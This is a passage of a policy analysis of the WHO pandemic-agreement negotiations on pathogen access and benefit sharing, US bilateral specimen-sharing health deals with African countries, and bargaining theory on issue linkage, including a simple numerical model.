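South Centre's *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) argued the opposite about a later Bureau text from January. It said the text would oblige countries to share pathogens quickly, but not to make manufacturers sign contracts or to enforce the contracts they signed. In *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex* (2026), civil society groups also objected to the January proposals and to the Bureau's lack of transparency in producing them.

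By September 2026 most developing regions had united behind standard contracts (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, said governments should not have to negotiate benefits during a pandemic. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said goodwill assistance could not replace the link between access and benefits.

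The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a cross-regional alliance, the Group for Equity, replied that there was "nothing unusual" about each side wanting to know what the other had committed to. Cullinan writes that the EU opposes such contracts, but the EU's own proposals from the previous year accepted binding contracts and objected only to making companies sign them.

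The drug industry wants governments to keep the share of production in Article 12 and add little to it. Its international federation, IFPMA, warned in its *Statement 23 March 2026* that overlapping and potentially conflicting obligations could discourage research. IFPMA has a commercial interest in fewer obligations, but the risk is real. If the terms are too demanding, a company may work on another disease or get the pathogen elsewhere.

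Experience with influenza supports the developing countries on this point. Fewer than half of influenza manufacturers had a contract with WHO in 2022, even though most still needed live viruses to make vaccine. A voluntary system for other pathogens would probably do worse, unless the exemption from national laws proved very attractive.

### Can a company download a sequence anonymously?

A contract requirement is of little use if nobody knows which companies have used the data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that in the July 2026 round, developed countries wanted anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries objected that they would then be sharing their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines and treatments that came from it.

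The EU's 2025 proposals would put sequence information in publicly accessible databases. Users would learn there that WHO expected them to share benefits and acknowledge whoever supplied the data, but they would not have to sign anything. Laboratories would record transfers of physical materials in an electronic system, but a company that worked only from sequences could stay unknown to WHO.

Industry argues that extra steps delay scientists when they have the least time. In its *Statement 6 July 2026*, IFPMA asked governments to reduce legal uncertainty and restrictions on pathogen data, and to build on the international databases that already work. Public laboratories that design tests share this interest.

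In November 2026 Pakistan said its region disagreed with the view that manufacturers could get sequences anyway. It argued that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). It said countries would share faster if they could see what they received in return.

Registration need not cause a long delay. Users of GISAID, the database through which Indonesia released its H5N1 sequences in 2008, already accept conditions before they get data. A health laboratory could register before an outbreak, so it would lose no time during one. The harder problem is that under the EU's proposals a country may also post the same sequence in an open database, where a company could get it without accepting the conditions.

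At the September 2026 round, negotiators largely accepted that each material and sequence should carry a permanent identifier. An identifier can help show which virus a vaccine came from if the developer keeps it with the data or has to disclose it, but it does not show who downloaded the sequence.

### Outbreaks that never become pandemics

The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency. WHO can also declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a lower level of alarm for an outbreak that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. In a pandemic emergency, the outbreak must also, among other things, be spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems, and seriously disrupting societies or economies, or be at high risk of doing each of these.

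WHO declared public health emergencies of international concern over Zika in 2016 and mpox in 2022 and 2024, though neither disease was as disruptive as COVID-19. If similar outbreaks did not qualify as pandemic emergencies, the affected countries could send samples and still have no claim to the 20%.

The Bureau's October 2025 draft would have required manufacturers to promise additional benefits, with options including access to products during a PHEIC. The EU changed this so that companies "may willingly choose" such commitments. Industry also prefers to decide for itself. IFPMA's *Statement 30 April 2026* cites the commitments industry had already offered for pandemics and for the periods between them.

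A duty that began at the PHEIC level would apply more often, and sometimes to products with a small market, which may be one reason companies resist it. Poorer countries are more likely to face an outbreak like Ebola than the next COVID-19, so benefits at that stage might be worth more to them than a share of vaccines in a rare global disaster.

This dispute has become tied to the question of which pathogens the annex covers. With a list, laboratories and companies would know in advance whether the rules applied to them, but the list could not include a virus that nobody had discovered. Assessing each new pathogen against agreed criteria could cover unexpected ones, but would leave more room for argument.

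In September 2026 governments moved towards using both a list and a set of criteria to define dangerous pathogens. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for Third World Network, describes the remaining argument, which was over wording. Most developed countries wanted the definition to cover dangerous pathogens "including" those on the list and those that met the criteria. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of", so that nothing else could fall within the system.

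The wording determines how far a government's duty to share could extend. With "including", another country could argue that the system covers a pathogen that is not on the list and does not meet the criteria. Critics of that wording want to know the limits of their obligations before they accept them, while supporters want to avoid a legal gap that would exclude an unexpected threat.

Ramakrishnan also reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause a PHEIC but would not promise to provide health products during one. A developing-country delegate told Third World Network that if the risk of a PHEIC was enough to require sharing, it should also be enough to require benefits. The argument is persuasive, and governments could address it by extending benefits to PHEICs or by narrowing the list of pathogens to be shared. Some developed and developing countries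 have suggested starting with a narrow list.

Influenza needs separate treatment because the 2011 framework already covers its potentially pandemic strains. The EU wanted the annex to leave that framework unchanged. A note in the negotiating text mentioned excluding influenza viruses, but negotiators removed it in September. The definition was still open to further consultation.

### When must a country share?

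Governments broadly agree that after a laboratory finds a dangerous pathogen, the country should identify it, assess the risk, notify WHO, and make materials and sequences available through designated institutions. By September 2026, they had not agreed whether any of these steps would be legally required.

The EU's 2025 proposals said that each country "shall" transfer materials within 48 hours of acquiring and assessing them, and sequences within 48 hours of obtaining them. The figure was in square brackets, so it was open to negotiation. For materials, the 48 hours would start only after the government had finished its own assessment, so a slow assessment would delay the deadline.

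A proposal under discussion in September focused on notification instead. A country would have to tell WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and would then share materials and sequences with others on request. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the EU wanted to prevent a government from keeping quiet about such a pathogen because it posed no immediate risk.

Other governments objected that scientists might find a new virus in a remote animal population with nobody at risk of infection. They wanted to assess the danger first and notify WHO only if it was serious enough to justify doing so. They also have reason to be cautious because other countries restricted travel within days of South Africa reporting Omicron.

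Both concerns are reasonable, and a short deadline for the assessment could reconcile them. A government would have time to check a finding but could not withhold it for long. The disagreement about benefits would remain. The developing-country delegate said developing countries would not accept a duty to share as long as developed countries refused access contracts and benefits at early stages, which makes the deadline a concession they could trade for those terms.

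### Money and technology between pandemics

Article 12 also mentions annual payments by manufacturers, similar to the payments under the influenza framework. The Bureau's 2025 draft would have made them part of every contract, with amounts based on the company's nature and capacity.

The EU wanted the payments to be optional. Under its proposal, a manufacturer and WHO "may" agree on an annual contribution in their contract, and they would specify how the money could be used. This would keep small companies from owing more than they could afford and let contributors see where their money went. But WHO could not plan a laboratory programme around contributions that any company could decline to pay.

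The influenza formula is based on seasonal sales and would be hard to apply to diseases without a regular market. The 2025 draft left the details to the first meeting of the treaty's parties, so a government could ratify the annex without knowing how much money the system would raise.

The two sides differ in a similar way over technology. The Bureau's draft gave manufacturers options that included granting companies in developing countries licences to make their products. The EU's text says only that a manufacturer "may consider" working with bodies such as the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges voluntary licences for medicines. South Centre's *Analysis of the European Union Proposal on the Pandemic Agreement Annex* (2025) found "structural gaps" that would compromise the integrity of the system.

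For a country with a factory, a licence may matter more than a donation. Under the EU's plan, a manufacturer could supply part of its 20% through partnerships with other companies, and these partnerships might include licences. That would give the manufacturer some reason to share technology, but it could choose its partners and might pick none in a developing country.

### Keeping pathogens at home

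The African Group wants to keep control of the pathogens because the promises made in return are weak. Under its "federated model", materials and data would stay with the country or a regional centre. A manufacturer would have to accept that centre's data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them.

The group proposed the model in July 2026 and asked for it to be discussed at the November round. Speaking for the group, Algeria warned that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who provide the materials. Algeria also called access and benefits "inseparable pillars".

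Under the EU's plan, a country would send materials to a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and consent in advance to their further transfer and use. It could then no longer withhold the samples if companies failed to deliver benefits. The federated model would preserve that option, which makes it attractive to governments with little else to bargain with.

It would also create more places where a request could stall. A scientist comparing viruses from ten countries might have to deal with several regional centres, each with its own staff and computer systems. Much would depend on whether users could accept a standard data access agreement in advance or had to negotiate one each time.

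The Zika outbreak showed that control over a virus loses its value once the virus spreads abroad. The model would therefore give African governments real bargaining power only for a short time, and the delay would do the most harm during that time.

Cullinan describes the EU's alternative as a "hybrid model". A compromise might keep samples in regional laboratories but put sequences in a shared database with registered users and one WHO contract. This would preserve some local control, and researchers would not need a separate agreement for every sequence. But it would require the African Group to give up sole custody of the data and the EU to give up anonymous downloads.

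### The missed deadline and the next rounds

The May 2025 resolution gave an Intergovernmental Working Group one year to finish the annex. In May 2026, WHO (2026) announced that its members needed more time. They moved the target to the assembly of May 2027, but could hold a special session in 2026 if they finished early.

| Date | Stage of the talks |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The working group begins |
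| 24 October 2025 | The Bureau circulates its draft annex |
| May 2026 | Governments miss the original deadline |
| 6–17 July 2026 | The seventh round ends without consensus |
| 14–18 September 2026 | The eighth round makes progress on the definition of pathogens |
| 2–13 November 2026 | The ninth round ends without a final text |
| 11–15 January 2027 | Next formal round |
| 15–19 February 2027 | Further round |
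| 15–25 March 2027 | Last round scheduled before the assembly |
| May 2027 | Target for adoption |

The November round seems to have narrowed some differences. According to an AFP report in Boursorama (2026), negotiators made progress on benefit-sharing within a legally binding system, on access to pathogens, and on the roles of laboratories and other partners. The co-chairs, Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil and Anne-Claire Amprou of France, spoke of significant progress and a constructive spirit. Officials have used similar language after several rounds, so their comments are not strong evidence that a deal is close.

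WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had opened the round by telling governments that they did not need "a perfect system for all time". That advice is sensible for percentages and lists of pathogens, which governments can revise later, but it is harder to follow on contracts. A poorer country that accepts a binding duty to share in return for voluntary benefits may have nothing left to offer when it asks for more.

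The disputes also depend on one another. If benefits began at the PHEIC level, developing countries might accept a wider list of pathogens and a shorter deadline. If companies had to register to access data, the African Group might have less need to keep it within its own countries. Negotiators discuss these issues in separate parts of the text, and each side has a reason to hold back a concession on one until it sees what it will get on another.

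### Negotiating without the United States

In January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order withdrawing the United States from WHO and American negotiators from the treaty talks. The US government says the withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the treaty. The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which created the pandemic emergency level that triggers the 20% target.

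The absence of the United States leaves one fewer large producer whose government could delay a text by objecting, but it also reduces what an agreement could deliver. Several of the most important vaccine companies are American, and the US government would have no treaty duty to encourage them to sign contracts or to allow exports of their products. If American companies made 40% of the billion doses in the earlier example and none of them signed, WHO could distribute at most 120 million doses instead of 200 million.

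American companies could still take part. The draft annex defines a participating manufacturer by its contract with WHO, wherever the company is based. The treaty will also be open to states outside WHO. A company that sells vaccines worldwide might sign to get samples or, under the EU's plan, to avoid dozens of national laws. But its own government could restrict exports in an emergency.

The withdrawal also leaves WHO without its largest funder just as governments plan to have it coordinate laboratories, negotiate contracts and distribute vaccines. The United States has begun to seek pathogen samples through health agreements with individual countries, which lets those governments trade their samples without waiting for the annex.

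## What happens when governments make pathogen deals one to one?

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the United States signed health agreements with 36 governments, 25 of them African. At least eleven of the African governments also agreed to send the United States samples of dangerous pathogens on request. In return, they get money for their health services and a limited claim to medicines developed from their samples. American companies can receive the samples from the US government without signing a contract with WHO.

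The deals are part of the "America First Global Health Strategy", which the Trump administration adopted after dismantling the US Agency for International Development. allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership*, a State Department release, reports more than $16.1 billion in American funding and more than $11.1 billion in commitments from the recipients. Each government signs a memorandum on funding, and some also sign separate agreements on specimens and on health data.

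### What the signed agreements require

Much of the early criticism concerned a leaked model agreement, which Bass reproduced in the newsletter article *First look* in November 2025. Under the model, a country must start sending specimens and related data, including genetic sequences, within five days of an American request. The agreement lasts 25 years. Both figures were negotiable, and the signed texts are milder.

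| Text | Deadline after a US request | Duration | American recipients outside government | Notice when the US passes samples on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked model | 5 days | 25 years | Up to 10 | No |
| Nigeria | 5 days | 5 years, renewable | No limit | Yes |
| Cameroon | 5 days | 10 years, renewable | Up to 10 | No |
| Eswatini | 7 days | 10 years | Up to 10 | No |
| Malawi | 7 days | 7 years | Up to 10 | Yes |
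| Mozambique | 8 working days | 5 years | No limit | Yes |

*Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) reports that at least nine African countries must send specimens within five days, but three of these five texts allow more time. All five cover new and emerging diseases with epidemic or pandemic potential, and none requires the United States to send specimens back.

The specimen deal that the U.S. State Department signed with Mozambique lets a national authority approve each transfer first, although the authority may not refuse unreasonably. Malawi's health ministry said in August 2026 that no data would leave without authorisation (Mwale, 2026, *Malawi, US finalise specimen deal, allay fears*). But the text the State Department published for Malawi contains no separate approval step.

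The U.S. State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* with Cameroon lets Cameroon decline a request if both sides verify that there is too little of a specimen to share. Under an unusual restriction, Cameroon may not then give that specimen to anyone else abroad, which would include a WHO laboratory. If more material becomes available, Cameroon must share it with the United States within 48 hours.

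### What the countries get in return

Cameroon, Malawi, Mozambique and Eswatini have nearly the same benefit clause in their deals with the United States. In the U.S. State Department text for Eswatini, the United States promises to prioritise Eswatini's request for a medical product immediately after its own domestic need if the product is "developed primarily" from Eswatini's specimens. It also promises to make best efforts to offer a price no higher than the U.S. government pays. Both promises depend on available funds.

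Bass points out that the agreement does not define "primarily", so the United States could deny a claim if a vaccine drew on sequences from several countries. The price ceiling may also do little to keep prices low. She gives the example of lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug that costs $28,000 per person a year in the United States and $55 in low-income countries. Domestic need can delay supply too, as it did with American vaccine donations in 2009.

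Nigeria got better terms. The U.S. State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* with Nigeria promises to "facilitate priority access" without placing Nigeria behind American demand. It also includes donations, though the United States may pay for them with aid it had already planned for Nigeria. Nigeria and Malawi also won acknowledgement in publications, which Indonesia had sought in its dispute with foreign laboratories.

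The main benefit is health funding. Premium Times' *Inside Nigeria-U.S. Health Deal* reports that the United States plans to give Nigeria about $2.08 billion between 2026 and 2030, with annual payments falling from $501 million to $237 million. Nigeria is to add about $3 billion of its own. If Nigeria fails to send specimens, the United States may reduce the aid or end the deal.

The duty to share may have more legal force than the promise of aid. Liberia's funding memorandum states that it "is not an international agreement" and creates no legal rights, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *America First, Malawi Last*. The specimen agreements, by contrast, appear in the State Department's series of treaties and other international acts. A government with a memorandum like Liberia's would have a formal duty to send samples but no legal claim to the money. The specimen agreements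 provide only for consultation if the two sides disagree, so no court or arbitrator can enforce even the promises on medicines.

### Refusals and a renegotiation

*Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, an analysis by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, lists eleven governments known to have signed specimen agreements: Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Ethiopia, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. Kenya and Tanzania signed funding memorandums but say they did not sign specimen agreements. A Kenyan official said his country would instead test outbreak specimens jointly with the United States.

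Kenya's dispute was over health data. According to Musenze's *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power*, the country's High Court halted parts of the deal that involved transferring sensitive data, pending a hearing on 16 February 2026. Later that month, Bulawayo24 reported that the deal was still suspended because of the case.

Zimbabwe rejected a $367 million deal with the United States in February 2026. A government spokesperson said the country would provide "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of access to the products. *African Digital Health Data Is a Condition of Global Health Funding* (Vota, 2026) reports that the government also argued a bilateral deal would undermine African solidarity in the WHO talks. The refusal cost Zimbabwe all its American health assistance, which the United States announced in September it had ended. About 1.2 million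 Zimbabweans had been receiving HIV treatment through programmes with American support.

Ghana refused as well. President John Mahama complained that Washington wanted information about endemic diseases, according to *Zambia Will Sign $3.6 Billion Health Plan With US* (Zimba and Imray, 2026). Local media reported that Namibia rejected some of the clauses. The United States later said it would phase out funding for Namibia's HIV programme, but neither government publicly linked the two decisions.

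Zambia held out for ten months and still got the aid without agreeing to share specimens. DW reported that the United States had earlier offered about $1 billion over five years, asked Zambia to add $340 million, and wanted specimens and data for 25 years. The agreement signed on 8 October 2026 has no specimen clauses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026). The United States committed $1.52 billion and Zambia $975 million, so Zambia's commitment rose by more than the American one from the earlier offer. MyJoyOnline's *Zambia signs US health deal after disputes over data-sharing* reports that Zambia also signed a data agreement, which its health minister said would cover only information for monitoring the programmes.

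Copper may have strengthened Zambia's position, since Washington also wanted access to minerals. The two governments disagreed about whether the health money depended on that access. *Inside the Zambia Health Funding Agreement* (Gawel, 2026) quotes an American official who said that no memorandum mentioned critical minerals. But Health GAP's *Zambia's Draft Memorandum of Understanding With the U.S. Government* cites a New York Times report on a State Department memo, which argued that Washington should be willing to deny Zambians HIV treatment "on a massive scale". The signed deal leaves minerals to separate negotiations.

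Semafor's *Africa health chief says 'huge concerns' over data security in US deals* (2026) reports that the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, warned of "huge concerns" over data and pathogen sharing in the American deals. His agency could not reject the deals on its members' behalf, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo signed a $1.2 billion agreement the day before Semafor's report.

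### How one deal lowers the price for everyone else

Countries can bargain over samples as a group only if the buyer cannot get them from one member alone. Suppose five countries have the same virus and a buyer who needs one sample would pay up to $100 million. If the countries negotiate together, they could each receive as much as $20 million. If one country sells separately for $30 million, it gets more than its equal share and the buyer saves $70 million, but the buyer no longer needs samples from the other four.

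Each country therefore has a reason to sell before the others, even though the group would earn more by waiting. If several try to sell first, the price could fall well below $30 million. The American agreements create a second source by contract, whereas the second source of Zika appeared by accident as the virus spread.

Pathogens are less interchangeable than in this example. A new virus may appear in only one country, which could then ask a high price. The American deals make that less likely too, because governments promise their samples before anyone knows where the next outbreak will start. The PIP Framework also relies on advance commitments, but seeks them from vaccine companies.

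The bilateral agreements also conflict with the African Group's federated model, which would require a company to sign a WHO contract before using African samples or data. Every specimen agreement in the table says that taking part in a multilateral arrangement "shall not prejudice" compliance with the agreement itself. Even if the African proposal became the rule, Nigeria would still have to send samples to Washington within five days, and the US government could pass them to a company that had never signed with WHO. Public Citizen warns that companies might ask the US government to select them to receive samples this way.

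Sequence data could spread further, because the agreements let a country post sequences in a public database if the United States requests it, and manufacturers anywhere could then download them. Public Citizen suggests that African governments always use shared databases instead of sending material directly. But the agreements appear to allow this only if the United States requests it, and the option covers only sequences.

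There is no clear evidence yet that the deals have changed the WHO negotiations. The African Group presented its demanding proposal in July 2026, months after most of the known specimen agreements, and more than 80% of its members reportedly support it. The deals have evidently not led the group to ask for less, but they have made its threat to withhold samples less credible, at least against American companies. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) had advised African countries to reject the specimen terms and coordinate their response.

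### Why a government might still sign

Separate deals are quick. Nigeria's specimen agreement took effect thirty days after it was signed, in January 2026. Negotiators had begun work on the WHO annex six months earlier but were still holding informal consultations in December 2026, according to Patnaik (2026) in *A Closer Look*.

The money also arrives whether or not there is a pandemic. The $501 million planned for Nigeria in 2026 is more than companies have contributed in total under the PIP Framework since it began. The Nigerian funding supports more than 25,000 health workers and programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A health minister with patients to treat this year could reasonably prefer that to an uncertain share of a future vaccine.

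Much of this money continues earlier aid rather than paying for samples. Lusaka Times puts American health funding for Zambia at $439.9 million in 2025. Five years at that rate would be about $2.2 billion, some 45% more than Zambia's new deal provides. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* found that in three of four newly released memorandums, the two governments' combined spending would fall between 2026 and 2030.

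One-to-one terms can suit a country's needs. Nigeria plans to move health workers onto its own payroll by 2030, and Mozambique kept its approval procedure and got a conditional promise that the United States would pay for transporting samples. But a government negotiating alone cannot easily tell which demands are firm. Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia secured funding without a specimen agreement, while Zimbabwe refused and lost its aid. The first three cases suggest that some of the eleven signatories gave away more than they had to.

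### Compared with the WHO bargain

Under Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, a country like Cameroon could receive products from WHO's common pool, some of them free, even if the virus came from elsewhere. Cameroon's agreement with the United States does not promise free doses. It gives Cameroon a claim only to products that rely mainly on Cameroonian specimens, and only after the United States has met its own needs.

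The American agreement could be more useful in a smaller outbreak because it covers diseases with epidemic potential, whereas the 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency. If Cameroon supplied the virus for a new treatment during a regional epidemic, it would have at least some priority under the American agreement but might have none under the annex.

A country can join both systems because the American texts permit other sharing arrangements, although Cameroon's restricts the sharing of scarce samples. But if American manufacturers could get samples from their own government, fewer might sign WHO contracts, and the common pool would shrink. Governments that signed only with the United States would share that loss with those that refused to sign.

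### What is still secret

Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* has no text for 17 of the 36 deals. It lists specimen agreements with Uganda and Ethiopia that the State Department reported to Congress without releasing the texts. The State Department posted five funding memorandums in March 2026 but removed them days later, according to Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*. Others became public through leaks or freedom of information requests.

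Most of the data-sharing agreements are also undisclosed. In the public copy of Nigeria's memorandum, the page for its data-sharing agreement contains only the words "See attachment" and "NOT FOR PUBLIC RELEASE". The specimen agreements do not name the American companies and institutions that may receive samples, and those with Cameroon and Eswatini don't require the United States to identify these recipients even to the source country.

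## When does withholding cooperation win benefits?

Indonesia withheld its H5N1 viruses, which led to years of negotiation and eventually the PIP Framework. Zambia and Zimbabwe both refused to promise the United States samples, but Zambia still received health funding while Zimbabwe lost its aid. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1970s when making cooperation on one issue depend on another brings benefits.

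### How a second issue makes or breaks a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979) applied the economics of exchange to diplomacy in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. Suppose that sharing a virus would leave one country 4 units worse off and a vaccine producer abroad 16 units better off. A shipment of vaccine would leave the country 10 units better off and the producer 10 units worse off. Neither transfer would happen alone, because the side making it would lose. Together they leave each side 6 units better off.

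Tollison and Willett acknowledged that most of the linkages in the news at the time had a different motive. Governments that dominated one issue, or could veto agreement on it, were using that power to get their way on others. The motives can be hard to separate in practice. Indonesia used its control over samples to push for concessions on vaccines, but an agreement could still have left both sides better off.

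*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or widen a range of terms that both sides would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate that range. Suppose two governments would each gain 3 by exchanging outbreak warnings. One then insists on a technology transfer from which it would gain 5 and the other would lose 8. The other government would end up 5 worse off under the package, so it refuses, and both lose the warnings. The Pandemic Agreement runs this risk, since governments cannot sign up to its prevention duties until they settle the annex on benefits.

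*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) distinguishes three forms of linkage, following the economist Giovanni Maggi. Governments can negotiate two issues together, punish a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another, or use the benefits of one agreement to draw countries into another.

Punishing a government on one issue for cheating on another can help when the issues differ, as viruses and vaccines do. Conconi describes a result that Bernheim and Whinston derived for firms colluding in several markets. Applied to governments, it means that linking punishment adds nothing if the two sides are alike and the issues are alike and do not affect each other. A government can cheat on both issues at once, so its gain from cheating grows along with the penalty.

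The order of talks matters too. In a model by Copeland that Conconi summarises, countries that export polluting goods want to settle free trade before they discuss pollution. A firm trade commitment would lead them to pollute more, which would strengthen their position in the later talks. Countries that import those goods want to negotiate both together. Poorer countries have a similar reason to settle the annex before the treaty opens for signature, because they would have less to bargain with once they accepted the prevention duties.

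Each additional issue and country makes bargaining slower and more expensive. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that early work on linkage already emphasised this. Conconi thinks it helps explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. The WHO talks involve both a complicated package and nearly 200 governments.

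### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

It is hard to test whether linkage works, because treaties leave a clearer record than failed talks. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) uses data on both to compare European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 where a government offered trade cooperation to similar negotiations without such an offer. The offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. That estimate falls to at most 23 points after allowing for offers that historians may have missed in failed talks.

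Governments offered trade in only 12 of 308 alliance negotiations involving European powers between 1815 and 1945; 127 of the 308 failed. Before 1860, when free-trade treaties were not yet accepted in European diplomacy, trade offers were associated with a lower chance of agreement. That sample is very small, but the result fits the common-sense point that a linked benefit helps only if the other side wants it.

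Poast (2013) examined whether linkage helps governments keep their promises in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* He studied buffer states, a hard case because they lie between two rivals and have trouble getting allies to stand by them. Buffer states with trade provisions in their alliances suffered fewer invasions, and their partners broke the terms less often.

In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American trade negotiations with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999. Japan and Europe opened their farm markets further when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods in the same talks. She argues that institutions make the link more credible.

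These studies support linkage in general but are only indirect evidence about linking samples to vaccines. Partners in a trade deal can usually check each other's compliance month by month, whereas a country that shares a virus may wait years for a vaccine.

### A model of the bargain

A simple model of a bargain over samples has two sides: a holder that controls the virus, and a buyer that wants it and can supply something in return.

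- C is the holder's cost of sharing, for example in trade lost when other countries learn of the outbreak.
- G is the holder's own gain from the common safety that sharing brings.
- B is the value to the holder of the promised benefit.
- q is the probability that the benefit arrives.
- V is the buyer's loss if it cannot get the virus or a substitute.
- r is the probability that the buyer finds a substitute after a refusal, such as another country's sample or a published sequence.
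- K is the buyer's cost of supplying the benefit.

The holder agrees if the benefit it can expect covers its net cost of sharing:

qB ≥ C − G

The buyer agrees if the payment it can expect to make is no more than its expected loss from a refusal:

qK ≤ (1 − r)V

Suppose C − G is 4, B and K are both 10, and V is 20. The holder needs 10q to be at least 4, so it must believe the promise has at least a 40% chance of being kept. The most the buyer would pay depends on r.

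| Chance of a substitute (r) | Most the buyer would pay | Values of q that suit both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 only |
| 0.9 | 2 | None |

When r rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the most the buyer would pay falls from 16 to 2. The holder still needs 4, so they can no longer make a deal. A more reliable promise would not change this, because a buyer certain to deliver would be paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

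In the middle of the range, a smaller promise can work better than a larger one. At r = 0.7 the buyer would pay at most 6, so it would not guarantee a benefit of 10. But it could guarantee a benefit of 5, which is more than the holder needs. Developing countries might therefore do better to accept a smaller share of vaccine production in return for a firmer guarantee of delivery.

A deal is also easier to reach if the benefit costs the buyer less than it is worth to the holder. If a benefit worth 10 to the holder cost the buyer only 4, a deal would be possible even at r = 0.9, with q between 0.4 and 0.5. Laboratory training may be such a benefit, since a well-equipped institute can teach foreign staff fairly cheaply.

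The model uses the same q for both sides, but they may disagree about it. If a buyer intends to deliver but the holder puts the chance of delivery at 30%, the holder refuses a promise that the buyer would have kept.

### When refusing hurts the holder too

If G is greater than C, the holder gains by sharing even if it gets nothing in return. For example, if C is 2 and G is 5, sharing leaves the holder 3 better off than refusing. A buyer that knows this has little reason to offer anything, because it can expect the holder to share anyway.

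Refusing then makes sense only as a way to get better terms later. Suppose the holder has one sample to share each year and loses 6 by refusing for two years. If refusing has a 50% chance of winning terms worth an extra 4 a year, the expected gain is 2 a year, and the holder needs three years of sharing to recover its loss. This assumes that no pandemic begins in the meantime. The holder might lose far more than it could ever win if a pandemic began that laboratories could have caught with the missing samples.

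Some of the benefit of withholding samples goes to other countries. Fidler wrote that the 2007 assembly resolution had "established the utility" of withholding samples to force attention to neglected problems. Any developing country could benefit from that precedent, but Indonesia suffered most of the diplomatic damage from setting it. Each country would therefore prefer that another one refuse to share. The precedent also alarmed people, and Fidler quotes a report by the journalist Helen Branswell that many feared a system in which countries would assess their potential gain before helping to stop a new disease.

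Refusing to share a virus harms the holder less if another country can supply the same virus, because the holder still gets the warning. But the refusal also puts less pressure on the party seeking the virus, so it wins fewer benefits.

### Samples now, vaccine later

The holder has to send the virus before it can get the vaccine, because a manufacturer needs the virus, or its sequence, to make a matching vaccine. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that when two parties exchange favours in sequence, the one that moves first risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

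Once the buyer has the sample, it no longer risks losing V. It compares what it would lose by keeping its promise with what it would lose by breaking it, and a pandemic increases the loss from keeping it. An article on Think Global Health, which applies game theory to the WHO talks, gives the British government's position as an example, since any early dose sent abroad cannot go to a British citizen.

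Suppose breaking the promise would cost the buyer 12 in penalties, reputation and lost access to future samples. The buyer then delivers if K is 10, but not if a shortage raises K to 15. A holder that puts the chance of such a shortage at 70% should set q at 0.3, below the 0.4 it needs, so it refuses at the start, even though both sides could have gained from a promise that held. Delivering every time would cost the buyer 13.5 on average, and at r = 0.2 it would pay up to 16.

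Trading partners often solve this problem by dealing with each other repeatedly. Conconi explains that agreements without an outside enforcer can last if the long-term punishment for cheating outweighs the short-term gain. But pandemics are rare, so a vaccine producer that breaks its word may not face the same choice again for decades.

### Making the promise easier to believe

Contracts signed before an outbreak save time because the parties don't have to negotiate while people are falling ill. They can also include penalties. In the example, a penalty that raised the cost of breaking the promise from 12 to 18 would make delivery worthwhile even in a shortage. But a company that expects to find a substitute may not sign, and a contract with a company does not stop its government from holding back exports.

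Yearly payments benefit the holder even before an outbreak. If there is a one in ten chance each year of an outbreak that calls for sharing, the holder's net cost of 4 averages 0.4 a year, and a yearly payment of 0.5 would cover it. The EU uses a continuing benefit of this kind in trade. According to Conconi, it gives extra tariff preferences to vulnerable countries that ratify certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

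Yearly payments shift some of the risk to the payer. When the outbreak comes, the holder already has the money and could save 4 by refusing. The holder would have to lose eight years of later payments to cancel out that saving. Money also cannot secure vaccine that other buyers have already reserved.

A stockpile puts doses in place before a pandemic, when giving them away is easier. But it is hard to know what to store, because a vaccine made for one strain of H5N1 may protect poorly against another, and nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an unknown virus. If the doses stay in the producer's country, its government can still keep them in an emergency.

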